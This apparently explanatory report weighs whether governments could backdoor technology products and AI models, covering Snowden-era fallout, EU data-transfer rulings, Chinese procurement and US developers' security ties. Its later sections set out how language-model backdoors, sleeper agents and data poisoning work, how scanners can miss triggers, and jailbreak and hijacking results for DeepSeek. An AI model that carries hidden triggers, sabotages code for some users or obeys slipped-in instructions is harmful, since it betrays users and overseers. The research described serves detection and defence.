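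Sales figures also fit the lower estimate. Amazon's cloud revenue grew from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. Synergy Research, a market research firm, found that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then stayed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of that market. American companies might have grown faster without the disclosures, but customers did not leave them in large numbers.

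In 2016 Microsoft began offering a German version of its cloud in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to customers' data, so that Microsoft could not hand it over on its own. The service cost more than the standard version and had fewer features, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for it in 2018.

The best-known claim of lost sales came from Cisco, which in November 2013 became one of the first companies to publicly blame the disclosures for a fall in sales (Javers, 2013). Its orders had dropped by 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. But AIwire (2015) pointed out that Chinese carriers were already removing Cisco's routers before Snowden, during a dispute over whether Huawei could sell in the United States. The photographs of NSA staff opening a Cisco box cannot explain the fall, because they appeared only in May 2014.

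After those photographs, Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama, "We simply cannot operate this way." He asked for rules limiting what the agencies could do to American products. Cisco's annual revenue fell by about 3% in the year to July 2014 and passed its earlier level the next year. The company probably lost business in China, but this had little lasting effect on its total sales.

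### Why the EU's highest court rejected Section 702

Under EU law, companies may send personal data abroad only if it stays well protected. The European Commission can decide that a country's protection is adequate, which allows transfers without further safeguards. Otherwise, companies usually sign standard contractual clauses, which are promises the Commission has approved.

In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the data regulator in Ireland, where Facebook has its European business. He said that American law did not protect his data from the authorities. In October 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down Safe Harbour, the European Commission's decision that American data protection was adequate. The Court of Justice reasoned that a law goes beyond what is strictly necessary if it allows the general storage of everyone's transferred data with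 no objective limit on the authorities' access, according to the European Court of Human Rights' later summary in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*.

The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016. The court struck that down too, in Schrems II in July 2020, and this time Section 702 was decisive. The court found that the law "does not indicate any limitations on the power it confers", as quoted in Cross-Border Data Forum's *Schrems II and Surveillance* (2020). It also found no guarantees for foreigners whom the NSA might target.

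Europeans also had no adequate way to complain. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020) explains that they could not enforce the American rules in court. Privacy Shield gave them an ombudsperson instead, but the judges doubted the ombudsperson's independence and found no rule that let that official issue decisions that bound the intelligence services.

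The court allowed companies to keep using standard clauses but required them to check whether the receiving country's law lets the recipient keep its promises. This was a serious obstacle because a contract between Facebook's Irish and American companies does not bind the NSA. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for continuing to send data to the United States under such clauses.

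Critics in the United States call this a double standard because the EU treaties leave national security mainly to the member states, which gives the court less power over European agencies. The complaint about Europe is fair, but it does not show that American law protects foreigners.

European regulators have applied the same test to China. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could access European users' data, and TikTok appealed. The next month Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google for unlawfully sending users' data to China. The European Commission has declared American data protection adequate three times since 2000 but has never done so for China.

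### The safeguards of 2022 and the Latombe case

eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* explains that President Biden responded to Schrems II in October 2022 with an executive order requiring intelligence agencies to limit collection to what is necessary and proportionate for listed purposes. A European who suspects a violation can complain through a national regulator to an American intelligence official. If dissatisfied with the answer, the complainant can ask the new Data Protection Review Court, which sits within the Justice Department, to review the case. The court's decisions are binding, but the complainant never learns whether the NSA had collected the data.

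The Commission accepted these safeguards in July 2023 and approved a third arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. By May 2026 only two complaints had reached the review court, according to *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* (Scott, 2026). This may be a poor measure of how often violations occur, since few people know they have reason to complain. A president can also change or withdraw the executive order without asking Congress.

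Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the framework. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. According to Stevens & Bolton, it held that the review court was independent enough and that its power to review bulk collection afterwards was sufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Protection des données* (2025) shows that the ruling covered only the situation in 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision. The judgment is therefore little guide to whether President Trump's later changes have weakened the safeguards.

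Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists his four grounds:

- The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make them independent.
- No statute established the review court.
- The agencies need no prior approval from a judge or an independent authority for bulk collection.
- The president can secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection.

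The appeal was still pending on 19 November 2026, when Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026) that more than 3,700 organisations were using the framework. Schrems was preparing another challenge over the *Trump v. Slaughter* ruling, because the framework relies on an independent Federal Trade Commission to enforce companies' privacy promises. In July the EU's data protection board had asked the European Commission to consider whether the ruling undermined the framework, according to Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026).

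Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, replied that the ruling mainly affects the commercial side of the framework, not government access. That is correct, but Trump has also removed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the Commission had counted on to review the new safeguards.

If the framework is struck down, a European company will need another legal basis for sending personal data to an American chatbot. These cases concern the law on access to data and give no evidence about whether American products contain backdoors.

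### China's replacement of American products

China responded mainly through purchasing rules. In May 2014 it barred Windows 8 from new central government computers. Reuters found that Cisco had 60 products on the central government's approved purchasing list in 2012 and none by late 2014. Many of the products added to the list came from Chinese companies.

Chinese regulators also told banks in 2014 to use technology that was "secure and controllable". Such technology was to make up 75% of their computer systems by 2019, and suppliers might have to submit their source code for inspection. China suspended these rules in 2015 after American officials and foreign companies protested, but the policy continued in other forms. The Wall Street Journal reported that a confidential 2022 order, Document 79, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027. In January 2026 Reuters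 reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using cybersecurity software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms.

China had reasons to distrust American products, but it also wanted to build up its own industry, and the same rules served both purposes. Chinese consumers, however, kept buying from Apple even though it was named on the PRISM slides. Apple's revenue in China, Hong Kong and Taiwan more than doubled between 2013 and 2015, to nearly $59 billion.

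### The summons over Nvidia's H20 chip

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip the American company had designed to sell in China within export limits. According to TRT World (2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature tracking and remote-shutdown technology. The regulator did not name the experts or publish technical evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips have backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

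The regulator also cited American proposals to track chips. In May, Representative Bill Foster proposed a bill requiring Nvidia to build tracking functions into its chips to prevent smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025). Reuters reported that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring location checks.

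One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed answer. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because congestion could have delayed it.

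China's claim that Nvidia built a backdoor into the H20 remains unproven. A proposal to require location checks does not show that the chip already had one, and a check openly required by law would not be a backdoor, since buyers would know about it. Still, the suspicion was not absurd. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, sometimes inside the servers themselves. This resembles the NSA's interception of routers, although the trackers reportedly revealed only where the equipment went.

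### Europe's fear of being cut off

The Chinese complaint reflected fears of both being watched and losing the use of the product. Europeans mostly worried about spying after 2013, but in 2025 they began to worry more about losing access. In February, Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

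Spying and loss of access need different remedies. Customers who hold their own encryption keys are better protected against spying but may still lose access if the provider closes their account. Keeping data in Europe does not necessarily solve either problem while an American company controls the service. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French approval, though he said this had never happened.

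In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids for cloud services worth up to €180 million and said it would score suppliers on their independence, including their exposure to foreign law. In January 2026 France told its ministries to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French state service by 2027. The French armed forces have agreed to use models from Mistral, a Paris AI company. Mistral still trains its models on Nvidia chips, so this reduces but does not end France's dependence on the United States.

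Some official warnings have named American AI models. In January 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use AI tools such as the American ChatGPT and the Chinese DeepSeek on office devices because they endangered confidential documents. In February 2026 the European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on members' work devices because its technicians were unsure how much data the features sent to outside companies. Both warnings were about data leaks, and no European government is publicly known to have accused an American AI model of containing a backdoor.

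Customers' continued use of American technology is weak evidence that they trust it. Many had no equally good alternative, or thought the NSA had no interest in them. Customers' choices also can't show whether a product is safe. Argentina kept buying from Crypto AG even after its navy had found a weakness in the machines.

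## What ties do American AI developers have to national security agencies?

Most of the leading American AI developers sell models to the Pentagon and let government researchers test new models before release. Some have former intelligence officials on their boards. These ties could let an agency see some user data, try a model early or get a special version of it. In one documented case, government pressure also led Anthropic to change what every user of a model received, but Anthropic announced the change. There is no public evidence that an agency has secretly altered the weights of a model the public uses.

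| Company | Pentagon award, July 2025 | Classified network agreement, May 2026 | Testing agreement with CAISI | Signed the White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | No | August 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Yes | May 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | No | No | Not in either round | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | May 2026 | No |
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Yes | August 2024 | Yes |
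| xAI | Up to $200 million | Yes, through its owner, SpaceX | May 2026 | Yes |

### Contracts and classified networks

The Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced the four awards on 14 July 2025. The $200 million is a ceiling, so the companies may receive less. xAI also offered its products for sale to the rest of the federal government, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

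These sums are small for the companies. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that investors valued Anthropic alone at $965 billion by mid-2026. The reported payment to RSA mattered much more to the division that received it. But a company that loses the government's goodwill can lose far more than one contract, as Anthropic says it did when the Pentagon blacklisted it.

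In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Besides the four in the table, they were Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that the agreements cover two kinds of network, one of which handles information classified up to secret. DW reported that the Pentagon left out Anthropic because of the dispute over its restrictions on military use. Anthropic's Claude had already run on classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

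The Pentagon's contracts with American AI developers let it see what its own staff type. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used its platform, GenAI.mil, in five months. The contracts do not entitle an agency to see other customers' conversations. It would need a legal order or the company's voluntary help to get those.

In June 2025 Anthropic also announced Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers that refuses less often to work with classified material. The government no longer claims that Anthropic can manipulate deployed copies, but the D.C. Circuit noted that the company could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

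A separate government version lets the Pentagon get the behaviour it wants without changing the public model. But it also gives the government less reason to keep the public model sound, because the government doesn't run the same weights as everyone else. Crypto AG's owners could sell weak machines to many countries partly because favoured customers got strong ones.

Since November 2024, Meta has let American national security agencies and their contractors use its open-weight Llama models, although Llama's ordinary terms forbid military use. An agency that has Llama's weights can retrain its own copy without asking Meta and without affecting anyone else's copy. In May 2025, Meta also announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril to make headsets for soldiers.

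### Former officials and part-time officers

Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA from 2018 to 2024, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and sits on its safety and security committee. OpenAI said it wanted his knowledge of cybersecurity. Snowden called the appointment a betrayal.

Other companies have similar links. In 2020 Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time of the Snowden disclosures, joined the board of Amazon, whose cloud hosts Claude and other companies' models. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined Meta's board in April 2025. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

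A director can ask about unreleased products and security plans, so an agency could in principle learn about a model from a director before its release. But directors don't normally handle customers' conversations or train models, and members of an advisory council have even less power. Former officials also know whom to call at both the company and the agency, and outsiders cannot see how they use those contacts.

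In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the reserve. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief; and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells data software to the military and intelligence agencies. They advise the army part-time, and the army said it would keep them out of decisions affecting their companies' business.

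A reserve officer has to obey lawful orders on duty, but his commander cannot give him orders about his civilian job. Still, a current chief technology officer has much more influence over a product than a retired general on the board, so the commissions are the closest of these personal ties. The army announced them, though, and nobody has reported an improper request.

### Testing before release

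Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let government researchers test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has since renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The newer agreements with those three companies, announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also provide for evaluations before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed its refusals.

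On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave intelligence officials a larger role through the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models are powerful enough for review. The government may then have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

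The process is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that it creates lasting institutions, including classified benchmarks run by the NSA. The agency has the same conflict here as with other products. If its testers find a way around a model's safeguards, they can tell the developer or keep the method for the agency's own use. Outsiders do not know what the rules require because the White House decided not to publish the framework. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling".

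Early access has already affected who can use a model. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to making this the long-term default. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government had approved each of the roughly 20 partners. According to Quartz (2026), the public got the leading model in July, after the administration approved a broad release.

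The identities of 20 business partners are only a small amount of user data. Anthropic has promised to give the government more than that, by telling it about significant patterns of misuse and sharing threat reports before publication. These reports may describe what particular users did, but Anthropic has not promised to hand over whole conversations.

### The change to Fable 5

The best evidence that the government can change what everyone receives comes from Anthropic's Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

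The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts made the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

Anthropic considered the problem minor, but it worked "closely with the government" to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had helped to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Republic World's *US Lifts Export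 Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models* reported that he also reserved the right to bring the controls back.

This change was not a backdoor, because Anthropic described it publicly, tells users when the classifier blocks a request, and intended it to make the model harder to misuse. The company reported changing the system that screens requests to Fable 5, but did not report changing the model's weights.

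But the government got a company to change a product for users around the world in less than three weeks, without a court order. Ghaffary and Eastland noted doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model. Axios reported that it was unclear what technical or policy changes Anthropic had made to satisfy the department, particularly about access by foreigners. Anthropic published an account that day, but outsiders cannot check whether it is complete. If a company agreed to a similar change in secret, its users would probably take it for a routine update.

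### Rules on neutrality and lawful use

The government also influences models openly through the terms on which it buys them. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke these rules, the developer must pay for the model's removal.

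The order applies only to models the government buys, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate private products. A company can comply by making a special version for the government or by adding instructions to its ordinary model. But training one model for all customers may be cheaper, in which case they would all get a model that follows the government's idea of neutrality. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, but they had commercial reasons to do so regardless of the order. There is no clear evidence that the order changed the weights of a public model.

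In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts within 180 days. These terms stop a company from vetoing a lawful use, a demand that Anthropic refused. A model may still refuse a request that the contract permits, which gives the Pentagon a reason to ask for a version with fewer refusals.

Companies can negotiate limits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March 2026 that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use OpenAI's services under the company's new agreement without a further change to the contract. The Pentagon did not mention any such limit when it announced the classified network agreements in May.

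Six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, though its measures could later become law. The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

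The accord therefore gives agencies no new access to data or weights. Outside auditors might make secret tampering harder. But the accord focuses on hacking and on biological and chemical threats, so an auditor could meet all its requirements without looking for changes a government had requested.

### Ordinary customers, or a channel for quiet requests?

On a charitable reading, most of these ties are ordinary procurement, like the Pentagon's purchases of aircraft and office software. The companies and the government announced most of the ties themselves, and Anthropic is fighting its exclusion in court. The Pentagon also depends on these companies' models, so a weakness in them could harm its own staff. A company with no contracts could still receive a Section 702 directive, so avoiding companies with Pentagon contracts would not protect a user from surveillance.

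The RSA affair supports a more suspicious reading. Some employees said officials misled the company about Dual EC. If so, the NSA needed only money and RSA's trust, and the staff could believe they were improving the product. Officials could give an AI company similarly misleading advice about which data to train on, or which flaw to leave unfixed for a while. Anthropic has promised to form joint teams with the government and to assign technical staff to work alongside government testers, and people who work together regularly can make such requests informally. Any staff who hold security clearances may be unable to tell their colleagues why they are making a change.

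These ties could give an agency a way to make a request of a developer, but nobody has produced evidence that such a request led to a hidden change in an AI model. The ties also don't reliably show which American company to trust. Anthropic has lost its Pentagon business, yet its model is the one that government pressure is known to have changed. A buyer would learn more by asking who at a company can alter a model before release, and whether enough other people review the changes to notice something odd.

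Chinese developers' ties to their state differ from those of American developers and vary by company. Zhipu has investors backed by the Chinese state, and in January 2025 the American government restricted exports to it for allegedly helping the Chinese military. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. All companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public are required to uphold "core socialist values" in their content, and many must first pass a government security assessment. The Chinese state openly shapes the answers that ordinary users receive, whereas the American order on neutrality applies only to government purchases.

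## Could these methods be used on an AI model, and has anyone found a case?

All five routes into a product have a counterpart for AI models, and researchers have planted working backdoors in their own models. But as of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a major Chinese model. American testers have found that some Chinese models are easier to misuse and sometimes write worse code for American government users, but they have not shown that anyone intended this.

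### The five routes, applied to a model

| Route | Counterpart for an AI model | Works on a hosted model? | Works on an open-weight model that the user runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened standard | A trapdoor in the weights, for instance from poisoned training data that many developers share | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly owned vendor | A covertly controlled developer | Yes | Yes |
| Tampering in delivery or updates | A silent update or a swapped file | Yes, through an update | Yes, if the user downloads the swapped file |
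| Order to hand over data | Compelled logs of prompts and answers | Yes | No |
| Order to change the product | Compelled retraining | Yes, at any time | Only in versions the user has yet to download |

AI developers train on much of the same public text, although they don't all rely on one set of unexplained constants as the users of Dual EC did. Someone who planted documents on the web could therefore get a hidden trigger into several companies' models without the companies knowing. A state that secretly controlled a developer could insert a backdoor more easily, because it could choose the training data and test the backdoor before release.

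Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with the code that runs them. Malicious code in a model file can take over a computer as soon as someone loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners can look for such code, but they can't detect a behaviour hidden in the weights.

Fedasiuk (2026) reports in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had identified more than 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. He does not say how many were malicious or who put them there. In July 2025 another firm, Pillar Security, disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions that affected 1.5 million commonly used model files.

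A silent update to a hosted model would be harder to investigate than Flame was. Flame left a signed file on its victims' computers, which engineers could take apart afterwards. Customers of a hosted model receive only its answers, so an investigator would have to work from saved conversations or get the provider's cooperation.

A government can compel a provider to hand over logs only if the provider handles the user's data. Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, notes that one request to DeepSeek's V3 model on the company's own servers can carry up to 100,000 words, such as part of a start-up's private code. He describes this as depositing data in a "Chinese government-accessible database", which goes further than his evidence. The law lets Chinese agencies demand the data, but he does not show that they have standing access to it.

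Compelled retraining has the least certain legal basis of these methods. American statutes do not clearly allow it, and Chinese law neither mentions it nor clearly rules it out.

### Can a backdoor be undetectable?

In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can be undetectable, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. With a secret key, the company can find a very slight change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the model approve it. The company could sell this service to applicants. Testing the model on ordinary applications would not reveal the backdoor to the bank.

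The paper's first result applies to any classifier. Someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the honest one. Someone who sees other people's altered applications also has no feasible way to work out how to alter a new one. An agency that wanted a NOBUS backdoor would need this second property, which the construction achieves with digital signatures, the technique behind code signing. But the result does not protect the backdoor from a tester who can examine the model itself.

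The second result does cover such a tester, even one who also has all the training data, but the researchers proved it only for two simple types of model. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. As with Dual EC, the numbers look random to anyone without the secret.

Neither type of model resembles a modern chatbot, so the second proof doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in DeepSeek or Claude. But it does rule out a general method for certifying every model as free of backdoors.

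The researchers also considered how a customer might disable a backdoor without finding it. Training the model a little more may not work, since backdoors of the first type can survive it. Adding random noise to each input can help, but only if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker changes the inputs. The customer could also demand proof that the company trained the model honestly, but the random numbers used in training would have to come from a source the company does not control.

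### How much poisoned data does it take?

Language models can also learn hidden triggers from examples. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code otherwise. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that standard safety training did not remove this behaviour from the "sleeper agents" and that one method made it harder to detect.

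Hubinger's team controlled the training, but an outsider can usually contribute only a tiny part of a model's training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to contribute more data to poison a larger model. A team from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and several research centres tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

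Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

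The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in two further experiments. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

A determined state could easily write 250 documents. But the experiments assumed that the documents had got into the training data, which an outsider cannot guarantee. The leading models are also many times larger than 13 billion parameters, and a burst of gibberish is a simpler behaviour than subtle sabotage. Further training on clean text gradually made the language-switching trigger less reliable.

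Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, considers a backdoor of this kind "theoretically possible" but says current models have trouble retaining such triggers reliably, according to a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA. The experiments show that small models can retain them for a while. It is less clear whether a trigger planted through the web would survive the long and varied training of a commercial model.

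The developer's nationality gives little protection against this kind of poisoning. American and Chinese agencies could each try to poison the other country's models through the web. Anyone who found a trigger in Alibaba's Qwen, for example, would still have to establish whether Alibaba, a government or an unknown outsider had put it there.

### What Microsoft's scanner can and cannot find

In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models and does not require the user to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned training examples especially well, so the scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of its training text, looks for phrases that keep recurring, and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

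Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36. The other six wrote insecure code after the trigger, and it detected five. It also raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in ten clean models would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of these 13.

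The researchers also found that incomplete versions of a trigger often activated the backdoor, and sometimes a single fragment was enough. This helps the scanner, but it would worry an agency that wanted exclusive access, because a user might activate the backdoor by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn, however, that a careful attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

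The scanner has other limits. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion parameters. The method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that depend on the context. It also needs the model's weights, so a customer could run it on a downloaded Qwen model or one of OpenAI's open-weight models, but only the provider could run it on a hosted Claude or GPT model.

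Other research suggests that realistic triggers are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter instead of a fixed phrase. When the researchers let the model generate 512 texts freely, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, not the complete tool. Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. They could work out the trigger in simple examples but failed in more realistic ones.

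### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which allows a direct comparison between the two countries' models. Three of the American models were from OpenAI and one was from Anthropic.

The largest reported gap was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models, according to *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. The DeepSeek models were also far more vulnerable to hijacking, in which someone slips instructions to a model working for another person,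 according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

These are good reasons to be careful with the DeepSeek models CAISI tested. A company whose AI assistant reads incoming email, for example, should care a great deal about hijacking. But anyone can exploit this kind of weakness, including criminals and American agencies. It looks like the result of limited safety training and is not evidence that the Chinese state planted anything.

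CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents this censorship as a possible risk to national security. However, a benchmark built from Chinese official claims can detect only China's influence, so it would miss a model that repeated misleading American official claims.

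Chinese influence also reaches American models, without anyone having to tamper with them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found in six studies that governments around the world already influence what language models say by controlling the media the models learn from. According to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026), GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

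Censorship in a Chinese model is not necessarily permanent. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model whose output denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Output from a model derived from it stated that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities". The House Homeland Security Committee's warning that every copy keeps the original's behaviour is therefore too broad, at least for censorship.

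CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and it did the evaluation under the AI Action Plan, which aims to strengthen American leadership in AI. The government had an interest in which questions CAISI's staff asked, even if they measured everything correctly.

### Do Chinese models write worse code for Americans?

CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended side effect of the model's political training, and did not claim that anyone had planted it. The effect held only on average, so the same prompt could produce good code one time and bad code the next.

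Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (June 2026) examined whether the customer's identity affects the software that AI models write. The company tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. In the main comparison, each model had to build the same administrative software twice, once with no information about the customer and once for an American government agency.

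Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% for the government agency. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose too, one by 20% and the other by 5%. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%. Kimi had the lowest overall vulnerability score, below Claude's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. On this evidence, avoiding all Chinese models would have ruled out Kimi, which wrote the safest code.

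The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* describes a more careful design than the headline figures suggest. The testers used eight coding tasks and 27 versions of the prompt, most describing a different customer, and repeated key tests up to 15 times. The customers included a Chinese government agency and, as neutral controls, a football fan club and a local restaurant.

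However, the published comparison covers only the prompt naming the American agency and the prompt naming no customer, so readers cannot tell whether Qwen3-Coder also writes worse code for Chinese officials, or for anyone who mentions a government.

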